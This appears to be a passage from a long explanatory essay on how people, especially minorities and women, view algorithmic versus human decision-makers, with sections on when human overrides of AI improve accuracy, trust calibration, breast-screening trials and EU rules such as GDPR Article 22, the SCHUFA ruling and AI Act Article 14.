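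The reminder in the first study gave people a reason to avoid the doctor but not the algorithm, so some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. To address this, the researchers removed the sentence about doctors in the fourth study and mentioned only that Black, Latino and Indigenous people were dying at three times the rate of White people. The reminder still had an effect.

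It is less certain that reminders affect minority participants more than White ones. The difference was in the same direction in the first, third and fourth studies, but was statistically significant only in the first. Bigman and colleagues also excluded people who failed certain checks, as they had announced in advance for the third and fourth studies. With everyone included, the overall effect of the reminder in those two studies was no longer statistically significant. One check asked whether the text had mentioned racial disparities, so excluding people who failed it may have made the groups with and without the reminder less comparable.

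In the Singapore study, 416 university students read about the shortage of equipment. Some also read that more than 95 percent of the country's cases were among its lowest-paid foreign workers, who slept 12 to 20 to a room. The additional text made students who placed themselves low on a ladder of social standing more favourable to the algorithm, but not those who placed themselves high. What they read gave no strong reason to prefer an algorithm, since using one would not make the dormitories less crowded. The students may simply have become more suspicious of whoever was in charge.

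Bigman and colleagues tested a similar idea in the third study by asking participants how far they accepted doctors' authority. The reminder lowered Black participants' average from 3.34 to 3.05 out of 5 and did not significantly change White participants' average. But according to the mediation analysis, this drop accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.55 points by which Black participants moved towards the algorithm.

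People need not belong to a minority to respond to a reminder of human bias. In the experiments on scarce resources in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), such a reminder reversed people's preference for a human. The researchers did not select participants by race. In the first experiment, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager assessed applicants and one where AI did. The preference reversed in two later experiments, with 369 and 318 people.

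### Who the human is

People can also suspect prejudice without a reminder, because of who the human decider is. Women are not a minority, but they often face prejudice when they look for work. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) let 118 unemployed Americans choose whether an algorithm or a human research assistant would assess their chances of finding a job. Participants believed they would earn an extra 50 cents if they got a better assessment than another participant, so they had a reason to choose whichever they expected to treat them more favourably.

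Of the 76 women, 66 percent chose the algorithm when the human was a man, and 39 percent when the human was a woman. In a second experiment, 164 women imagined applying for their dream job, and the shares were 46 and 25 percent. The second result agrees with the first, but it is a little less secure than it looks, because Pethig and Kroenung found no significant difference in their planned sample and then recruited 200 more people.

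These women did not like algorithms more than men did. In the first experiment, most of the men chose the algorithm whether the human was a woman (71 percent) or a man (60 percent). The women's choice depended heavily on who the human was. Ines might likewise choose the software at the branch with the prejudiced officer and the human at her own branch, where the officer is a woman, without changing her opinion of the software.

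Women also had some reason to distrust the algorithm. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a program for screening job applications because it marked down those containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. Pethig and Kroenung think such reports are unlikely to outweigh women's daily experience of bias from colleagues and hiring managers.

Black Americans do not always prefer a machine to an official of another race. In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao and Wright (2022) ran a conjoint experiment in which 970 Americans imagined they had applied for welfare and chose who should check whether they were eligible and whether their application was complete. The algorithms and officials they chose between varied in training, and the officials also varied in race and gender.

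Black respondents were 16.6 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm, and White respondents were 11.6 points more likely. Black respondents also preferred Black officials to other officials by more than 10 points, while White respondents did not favour officials of their own race. In the pairs where Black respondents chose between an official and an algorithm, Gaozhao and Wright found that they clearly preferred the official if the official was Black, but otherwise had no clear preference.

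Gaozhao and Wright predicted that minority respondents would prefer the algorithm to an official of another race or gender. Their results do not support this, but too few Black respondents saw each kind of pair to rule it out. The results still give some reason to doubt that Black citizens would welcome automated welfare offices, because the Black respondents liked Black officials best as reviewers, and software could replace those officials.

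The women in this experiment behaved differently from the unemployed women. They preferred female officials to male ones by 7.6 points, but when the alternative was an algorithm, the official's gender made little difference. Perhaps this is because there is much less room for prejudice in checking whether a form is complete than in judging somebody's chances of finding work. Respondents also expected the algorithm to apply rules no more consistently than an official would, and thought it less likely to treat applicants equitably.

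The type of work matters too. Gaozhao and Wright cite a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser on traffic tickets, in which Black citizens, but not White ones, tended to think better of automated enforcement than of police officers. Relations between the police and communities of colour have long been hostile, so the human alternative to the machine was less trusted than a welfare official.

### When the machine discriminates

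The second prediction is that people who have suffered discrimination will expect it from machines too. In Bosri and colleagues' survey, minority participants were less accepting of automated prison sentencing. This supports the prediction quite directly, since nobody had told them about any bias. Most of the other evidence is about how people react after researchers tell them that a machine treats some people worse.

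Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of another race who shared their gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system and it treated one of them worse, for example by charging higher interest on a loan. For half of the participants, the person treated worse was always the participant, and for the other half it was always the friend.

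The 162 people of colour trusted the system less when it disadvantaged them (an average of 2.49 out of 7) than when it disadvantaged the friend (2.89). The 442 White participants trusted it more when it disadvantaged them (2.84) than when it disadvantaged the friend (2.57). Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that racial identity shapes how people see biased algorithms.

The friends' race may help explain this result. Every White participant chose a friend of colour. When the system disadvantaged a person of colour, White participants and participants of colour trusted it about equally little (2.57 and 2.49). Both groups may have been reacting to a familiar kind of racial discrimination rather than to whether they themselves had lost. The comparison is not exact, because 42 percent of the participants of colour chose a friend from another minority group. But the explanation fits White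 participants' belief that such a system was much less likely to disadvantage them in everyday life than to disadvantage their friend (3.50 against 4.32 out of 7). They may therefore have seen their own higher interest rate as a fluke.

In none of the scenarios did a person make the decision, so the experiment shows that discrimination lowers trust in a machine, but not that people of colour would trust a human more. A bank clerk who offered them worse loans might have lost even more trust, since people tend to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

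In a study by Johnson and Zhang, a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents read about a school district that could not afford tutors for every pupil who needed one. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared it with one other method: a school counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, a simple rule or a lottery weighted towards need. Overall, 63 percent thought the algorithm was fairer, including 81 percent of those who compared it with the lottery.

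Parents then learned that the algorithm had failed children whose families moved often, many of them poor. It had no test scores from their old districts, so it rated them as low need and never recommended a tutor. After reading this, 37 percent of the parents who had called the algorithm fairer recommended against using it. The share was about 44 percent among parents with a high school education or less and 34 percent among those with a college degree. Parents with household incomes below $30,000 were about 8 percentage points more likely to turn against it than those with incomes above $100,000.

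The people closest to the harm thus objected most, but parents differed by class rather than race. Black and Hispanic parents turned against the algorithm only slightly more often than White parents, and the differences were not statistically significant. This may be because the bias in the story affected poor children. A racial bias could well have divided parents differently. Johnson and Zhang also found few consistent racial differences in which method parents initially thought fairer. In their written explanations, however, Black and Hispanic parents were more likely than others to object to impersonal knowledge of a child.

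Poorer parents may not have chosen the method that would serve their children best. Even before they read about the bias, only 40 percent of parents with a high school education or less thought the algorithm was fairer than requests from parents, compared with 70 percent of those with a college degree. Yet earlier research that Johnson and Zhang cite found that schools respond more to educated, well-off parents who know how to press their case. Participants read about the algorithm's bias but were not told about this one.

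### What people compare the machine with

Whether people come to favour the machine more or less seems to depend largely on whose faults they have in mind. Participants favoured the algorithm more after Bigman and colleagues told them about unequal deaths and biased doctors, but not about biased algorithms. In Johnson and Zhang's study, many parents favoured the algorithm less after being told about a biased one, with no mention of biased counsellors.

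In a survey experiment reported in 2026, question order alone changed how much discrimination people expected from AI and from human recruiters. More than 11,000 people in eight European countries rated how likely they were to face discrimination from each if they applied for a public-sector job. Half answered about AI first and half about recruiters first. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people worried more about recruiters after thinking about AI, and less about AI after thinking about recruiters.

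In both cases, the comparison improved views of AI and worsened views of the human. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that anyone who wants the public to accept an AI system could talk about the failings of human officials instead of showing that the system is fair. Neither announcement states how large the changes were or whether they were larger among minorities.

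This could happen even when people know the machine is biased. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 716 Americans read about a company that used an algorithm to help screen job applicants. In the scenario, an investigation found that the algorithm scored Black applicants lower than White applicants with similar qualifications. Some participants had first read two paragraphs on how employers have long discriminated against Black applicants and still do.

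Participants rated the fairness of the algorithm's scores from −3 to 3. Minority participants gave an average rating of −1.56 without the history and −1.17 with it, while White participants gave −1.32 without it and −1.59 with it. Both groups therefore rated the scores as unfair either way, but the history made minority participants' ratings somewhat less negative. Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of past human bias may make an algorithm look more objective by comparison, even to people from groups that it disadvantages.

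Lima and colleagues write that minority participants also trusted the algorithm more after reading the history, but the rise of 0.19 points could easily be due to chance. Only 127 of the 344 minority participants were Black, although the algorithm discriminated against Black applicants. The comparison with humans also does not explain why White participants trusted the algorithm less after reading the history. They may have learned something from it that minority participants already knew.

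The second prediction assumes that people understand how a machine can pick up old prejudices. Lima and colleagues therefore told some participants that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions and would repeat their biases. Overall, this barely changed how fair people thought the algorithm was or how much they trusted it. But everyone had already read that the algorithm discriminated, so explaining how this happened may have added little. The explanation might matter more to someone like Ines, who does not know whether her bank's software is biased.

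Different groups may also want different things from the same machine. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments, with 1,193 people, on algorithms that help companies choose whom to interview or help courts decide whom to release on bail. One kind treated all groups alike, another favoured historically privileged groups, and a third favoured groups that had suffered discrimination.

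People of every race, gender and political leaning approved of the first kind of algorithm, which treated everyone alike, and condemned the second, which favoured the privileged. They disagreed about the third. For bail, minority participants liked it as much as the first, and majority participants disliked it as much as the second. For hiring, liberals and conservatives disagreed about it. A court that called its software "fair" could therefore gain one group's approval and lose another's, depending on which kind of fairness it meant.

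### The option that few studies offer

Most people in the surgery study wanted a doctor who had a computer's recommendation, but none of these experiments on minority groups or women offered all three options of a human alone, a machine alone, and a human advised by a machine. In the study by Lima and colleagues, algorithms did advise humans, but participants could not compare this with an algorithm deciding alone. It is therefore unknown whether minority groups prefer advice to automated decisions as strongly as other people do.

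There is good reason to think that minority groups might not share the usual preference for AI that only advises. Suppose the software at Ines's other branch estimates her risk at 8 percent, below the bank's limit of 10. She gets the loan if the software decides, but the prejudiced officer can still refuse her if he reads the estimate and then decides. For someone who fears the officer more than the software, the arrangement that most people find reassuring leaves the decision to the person she hoped to avoid.

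If the software was instead trained on his past refusals and puts her risk at 12 percent, a careful and fair officer could correct it, but this one probably would not. Ines might be best served by a rule that let officers overturn the software's refusals but not its approvals, because this officer's prejudice could then do her no further harm and a fairer colleague could still help her. She could not choose this rule in a survey that offered only "a human" or "an algorithm".

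## Whether a human in charge makes decisions better

Letting officers overturn the software's refusals improves decisions only if most of the refusals they overturn are mistaken. People prefer machines that only advise, partly because they expect humans to pick out the machines' mistakes.

### When overriding a machine helps

Suppose that software decides 1,000 claims for sickness benefit, each with a yes or a no, and gets 900 right. A caseworker reviews them all and overrides 100. In the terms of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, an override is corrective if the AI was wrong and detrimental if it was right. Each corrective override adds a right decision and each detrimental one removes one:

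right decisions = 900 + corrective overrides − detrimental overrides

| The caseworker's overrides | Corrective | Detrimental | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| 100, half of them on errors | 50 | 50 | 900 |
| 100, 60 of them on errors | 60 | 40 | 920 |

The caseworker therefore helps only if more than half of her overrides correct errors. This is hard because only a tenth of the software's decisions are wrong. If she overrides 50 of the 100 wrong decisions, she can override no more than 50 of the 900 right ones and still break even, so she must be at least nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. If the software got 990 claims right, she would have to be at least 99 times as likely. Better software leaves her fewer errors to correct and makes it harder to correct them without overturning good decisions.

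The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a sick person is three times as bad as wrongly paying a healthy one, overturning refusals is worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of the overturned refusals were wrong. This is another reason to let officials overturn refusals more freely than approvals, even if fewer decisions are right overall.

### Trust that matches the machine

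A person reviewing a machine's decisions needs calibrated trust, which means trust that matches the machine's abilities. In their influential paper *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) call trust that exceeds those abilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

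A caseworker who knows only that the software is right nine times in ten can't tell which claims to override. Her trust has to vary with the software's reliability from claim to claim, just as the loan officer's trust should differ between a schoolteacher's application and Ines's. Lee and See call this "resolution."

Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and the opposite, neglecting automation that could help, "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the software is meant to detect something rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 9 of them along with 5 percent of the honest ones. It classifies about 95 percent of claims correctly, yet about 50 of its 59 flags are false. A caseworker who finds this out may start to dismiss the flags, including the nine correct ones.

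Parasuraman and Riley also described automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate tasks without considering how this affects the people who work with the machine. The operator is left with whatever wasn't automated, like the loan officer with three hundred drafts to sign before lunch.

### Combined decisions compared with humans and machines alone

Most experiments find that people make better decisions with AI than without it, but worse decisions than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after getting the AI's input.

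Combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI [−0.39, −0.07]). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a human lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the pooled studies found both patterns in two tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, participants alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and participants with the AI's advice 69 percent, so they would have done better by always following it. When classifying pictures of birds, participants alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

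Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone is slightly biased against the combination. When the human and the AI are about equally good, chance makes one of them look better in any given experiment, and the comparison always uses that one. The results also varied enormously and came from tasks that researchers chose to study, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination showed a gain of 0.19, though this could be due to chance, while decisions showed a loss of 0.27.

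More recent AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. The human checks of the agents' work were small. All the papers had gone through peer review, which takes time, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than people have now. If AI keeps getting better at these tasks, more of them will resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

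*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that people who make the final decision lose accuracy by rejecting correct AI advice. The study analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten data sets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it was right and a person had initially disagreed, the person adopted its answer in only 34 percent of cases. When it was wrong and the person had initially been right, the person kept the right answer in 80 percent of cases.

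We can use these figures for a rough version of the override calculation. In 100 typical cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in about 21, and the person overrode it in 14 of them. It wrongly disagreed in about 13, and the person overrode it in 10. Only 10 of the 24 overrides, fewer than half, rejected wrong advice, so the person with advice made about 73 or 74 right decisions, compared with 69 alone and 77 for the AI.

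People in these studies made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, which led them astray in only about 3 cases in 100. This is surprising if one expects reviewers to approve whatever the machine suggests, though the participants had more reason to pay attention than an official at the end of a long day.

### Public officials with conflicting evidence

A series of Dutch experiments also found little sign of automation bias. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked participants to act as school board members and decide which of three new teachers would lose her job. Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score that predicted her future performance. Some read that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from consultants, but all read that it was 95 percent accurate.

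The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to follow the score or the evaluation. The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

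The difference was statistically significant only among civil servants, who followed the algorithm less often than they followed consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, because people did not follow an algorithm more readily than they followed consultants. About one citizen in ten followed the algorithm despite the contrary evaluation, but it isn't clear that they were wrong to. If the score really was 95 percent accurate, the large majority who overrode it may have trusted it too little.

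The task also made the conflict very easy to see, because the evaluation appeared next to the score in a small table. Marek's caseworker would first have to find the holiday pay in his file. Earlier evidence of automation bias, mostly from aviation and healthcare, included people who failed to look for other information at all.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had either a Dutch or a Moroccan surname. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her if the name was Moroccan and 8.6 percent if it was Dutch. This difference is significant only on a one-sided test, and it came almost entirely from participants who thought the score came from consultants, where the shares were 12.9 and 6.2 percent. Among those given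 an algorithm's score, they were 11.6 and 10.6 percent, so the experiment is weak evidence that people use a machine's advice selectively.

The civil servants did the reverse, dismissing the teacher less often if she had a Moroccan name (5.0 versus 8.3 percent). They took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, both a tax algorithm and the officials who checked its results had discriminated. Many participants mentioned it without being asked. The scandal may have made them more careful, but nobody knows how long such an effect lasts.

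Evidence from real courts is more worrying. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges released more defendants at first, but that the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. If the scores were equally reliable for both groups, these overrides made the decisions less accurate as well as less fair.

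### Warning people that the AI may be biased

A warning about bias might lead people to override an AI more fairly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who had no legal expertise, half of them Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was against one ethnic group. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

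Participants were correct about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions. Daish and colleagues also calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, whichever group it favoured. This gap shrank when the AI gave advice and shrank further with the charts. They conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

This conclusion is doubtful because participants decided a different number of cases in each condition: 8 alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. When deciding alone, they saw only four candidates of each race, so one extra mistake produced a gap of 25 points. With the charts, they saw 16 of each race, and one extra mistake produced a gap of about 6 points. The last column of the table shows the average gap to expect from participants who have no racial bias and a 60 percent chance of getting each case right.

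| Condition | Cases | Average gap found | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and decided that the different numbers of cases would not matter. But the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce, and chance alone would make them shrink in the same way. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the gaps reflected racial bias or that the charts reduced it.

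The charts had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with the AI (59 percent without them and 57 percent with them), but they lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. Because the AI was no better than a coin toss, the experiment can't show how such charts would affect people who work with a good AI.

### An aid that worked in breast cancer screening

Breast screening and colonoscopy provide the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The largest test is a Swedish trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would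 read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women who did not have cancer. The radiologists in the AI group also had fewer mammograms to read.

The benefit to patients is less certain. The trial's main measure was the rate of breast cancers diagnosed between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial's results imply that AI helped find about 76 more cancers at screening, but that only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would not have caused trouble for years, if ever. Finding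 these cancers early could still save lives, but longer follow-up is needed to show whether it does.

Unlike an adviser whose verdict a doctor accepts or rejects, the Swedish software also decided which women got a second reader. This small automated decision let radiologists spend more time on the difficult mammograms. In *AutoAnalysis*, too, combinations of humans and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this comparison is exploratory.

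The trial shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but it did not test AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI alone with the first human reader on a different set of about 116,000 cases from five screening services. For every 1,000 women, the AI detected 9.33 cancers and the human detected 7.54, but the AI would also have called back 65 women for further tests, compared with 55 for the human. A radiologist who could dismiss the AI's false alarms without dismissing the additional cancers it finds would improve on it, but neither study shows how often radiologists manage this.

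### Helping reviewers tell good advice from bad

Designers often try to help reviewers by having the AI explain its advice. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change accuracy.

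An explanation can make decisions worse if it is convincing whether or not the advice is good. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions in tutoring, written reasoning from the AI significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant words had no such effect. Even when they saw only the AI's label, participants in the two groups the study compared adopted the AI's answer in 66 and 76 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

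The two large reviews seem to disagree about explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect, but the 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over humans working alone. If the AI is right more often than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more will usually raise accuracy. An explanation could therefore produce these gains without making people better at telling good advice from bad.

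Another approach is to show how confident the AI is. This should help with resolution, because a caseworker could check the doubtful claims and leave the rest. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability, but the 2024 review found no significant effect on performance. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying confidence did not significantly increase trust, and one participant "wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level". Higher trust would have been an improvement only if the AI's advice warranted it. A confidence score can also be wrong, so the caseworker may have to check it as well as the advice.

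Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Forcing people to think first and giving them a second opinion had positive effects. Showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference, and neither did several kinds of explanation. Across all methods, they counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect.

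Slowing people down mainly protects them from accepting bad advice. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the bigger problem was that people stuck to their own wrong answers, which lost them about 14 cases in 100. Someone who has just committed to an answer may be even less willing to give it up. Making such reviewers more sceptical could lower their accuracy, even if it reduced overreliance.

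Berger and colleagues propose having a human and an AI judge each case separately, without showing the human the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it did better in all ten data sets. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all about fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 percent of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

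This is a larger and more consistent improvement than explanations or confidence scores have produced, but between 22 and 49 percent of the cases in each data set needed a second human. Berger and colleagues calculated the results from judgements that people had already made, so nobody has shown that busy officials would work this way. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the method gets about 77 cases in 100 right, no better than the AI alone. Its advantage over full automation is that at least one human has independently reached every decision. Someone like Marek could value that even if it didn't make the decision more accurate.

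### Whether people trust human review too much

The public is partly right about human review. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected a human who always worked alongside an algorithm to be more accurate than either alone. The experiments support their preference for a human with AI over one without it. But when the AI is better than the human at a task, giving the human the final say usually makes decisions less accurate, and people do not seem to expect this.

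As with the caseworker, hospital patients who would follow a physician over an AI when the two disagree improve accuracy only if the physician is right in more than half of those disagreements, assuming that one of the two is right. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in about 62 percent of disagreements. The figure would differ for a specialist with a weak AI, so patients would need to trust human review more for some diagnoses than for others. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would need resolution as well as calibration.

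None of these studies directly measured how accurately the public predicts human reviewers' performance. Researchers could describe the 1,000 claims to people, ask how many of the 100 errors they expect a caseworker to catch and how many correct decisions they expect her to wrongly change, and then compare the answers with what real caseworkers do. If people expect her to catch 80 errors and wrongly change almost no correct decisions, but she actually catches 30 and wrongly changes 50, their trust in her is much too high.

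Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people give a reviewer less credit if they know she usually follows the algorithm, but people can rarely learn this from a refusal letter. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can shape a reviewer's attention and confidence even when she formally makes the decision. Someone who knows only that "a human reviewed your claim" could easily imagine that the reviewer's judgement was more independent than it was. Ben Green has argued that legislators can make the same mistake. A reviewer who cannot improve the decisions may end up as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors she could not prevent.

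The experiments may also underestimate what a good reviewer can do. In the hotel-review task, the person and the AI judged the same text, whereas a caseworker can call Marek and learn what the lump sum was for. An override based on a new and decisive fact is much more likely to correct an error than one based on a feeling about the file, though Grove and Meehl found that more information is not always enough. An agency could find out whether its own caseworkers help, but it would have to record their overrides, investigate a random sample of them along with some decisions the caseworkers left alone, and publish how many overrides corrected an error.

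## What laws and institutions require, and what happened when machines decided

An agency may want to keep its caseworkers even if it has never checked whether they correct the software's errors. Institutions have other reasons for leaving decisions to people, and most of these would hold even if people made slightly worse decisions.

Liability is easier to assign when a person makes the decision. If a doctor misreads a scan, a court can ask what a competent doctor would have seen, and a regulator can take away her licence. If software made the diagnosis alone, the court would have to work out whether the hospital or the manufacturer had been careless, or neither. Public bodies in many countries must also give reasons for their decisions, so that the people affected can dispute them and judges can review them. A caseworker can write down why she refused a claim for sickness benefit, though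 she may leave out how much she relied on software.

Agencies also need the public to accept their authority. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that much of their legitimacy comes from their expertise and their ability to respond to unusual circumstances, which an algorithm with fixed rules lacks. He also describes a less respectable reason for keeping a human: the human can take the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. Although the police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, he blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer.

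### When a score counts as the decision

The main European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads this as a ban in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it.

Software may still decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. In all three cases, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

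These exceptions could cover both Ines and Marek. Ines's bank could argue that it needs automated decisions to make loan contracts, or ask her to consent on the application form. A parliament could pass a law that lets Marek's agency automate its refusals. In such cases Article 22 lets the software decide but gives people a hearing and a way to correct mistakes, which participants in the fairness experiments said they missed.

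The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an institution might hope to avoid it by adding a human at the end of the process. The CJEU made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked the company what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

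The CJEU disagreed. A German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU held that where a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is already an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the refusal because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give her a proper one because it generally doesn't know how the score works. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

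The ruling makes it hard to draw a simple line between a decision aid and an automated decision. SCHUFA's score counted as a decision even though banks were free to ignore it. Its status depends on how banks use it, so the same score could be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it and only advice at one that often doesn't. SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend partly on what its customers do.

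The ruling does not fit Ines's case exactly, because her bank calculates its own estimates without an outside company and has all the information it would need to explain a refusal. A court would probably ask instead whether the loan officer contributed anything to the decision. How often she departs from the software would be obvious evidence.

How often an officer agrees with the software would be misleading evidence of whether she reviews its decisions. If the software is right 99 times in 100, an officer who reads every file carefully will agree with it almost every time, and so will one who signs without reading. Green notes that European and British guidance treats decisions as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. An officer trying to meet that standard might overrule good decisions just to show that she was involved. A court would learn more from how long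 she spends on each file, what information she has apart from the software's estimate, and whether she can overrule it without getting into trouble.

### Oversight by design and review on request

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in lending, hiring, education, public benefits and courts. Their makers must build them so that people can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. But awareness may not help much. In research that Green cites, the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

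Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to decide each case. A system that refuses loans by itself could comply if a competent person monitors it and can step in, which is close to the arrangement where the loan officer has a veto. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

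None of these requirements is binding yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as lending and hiring. Other high-risk systems have until 2028.

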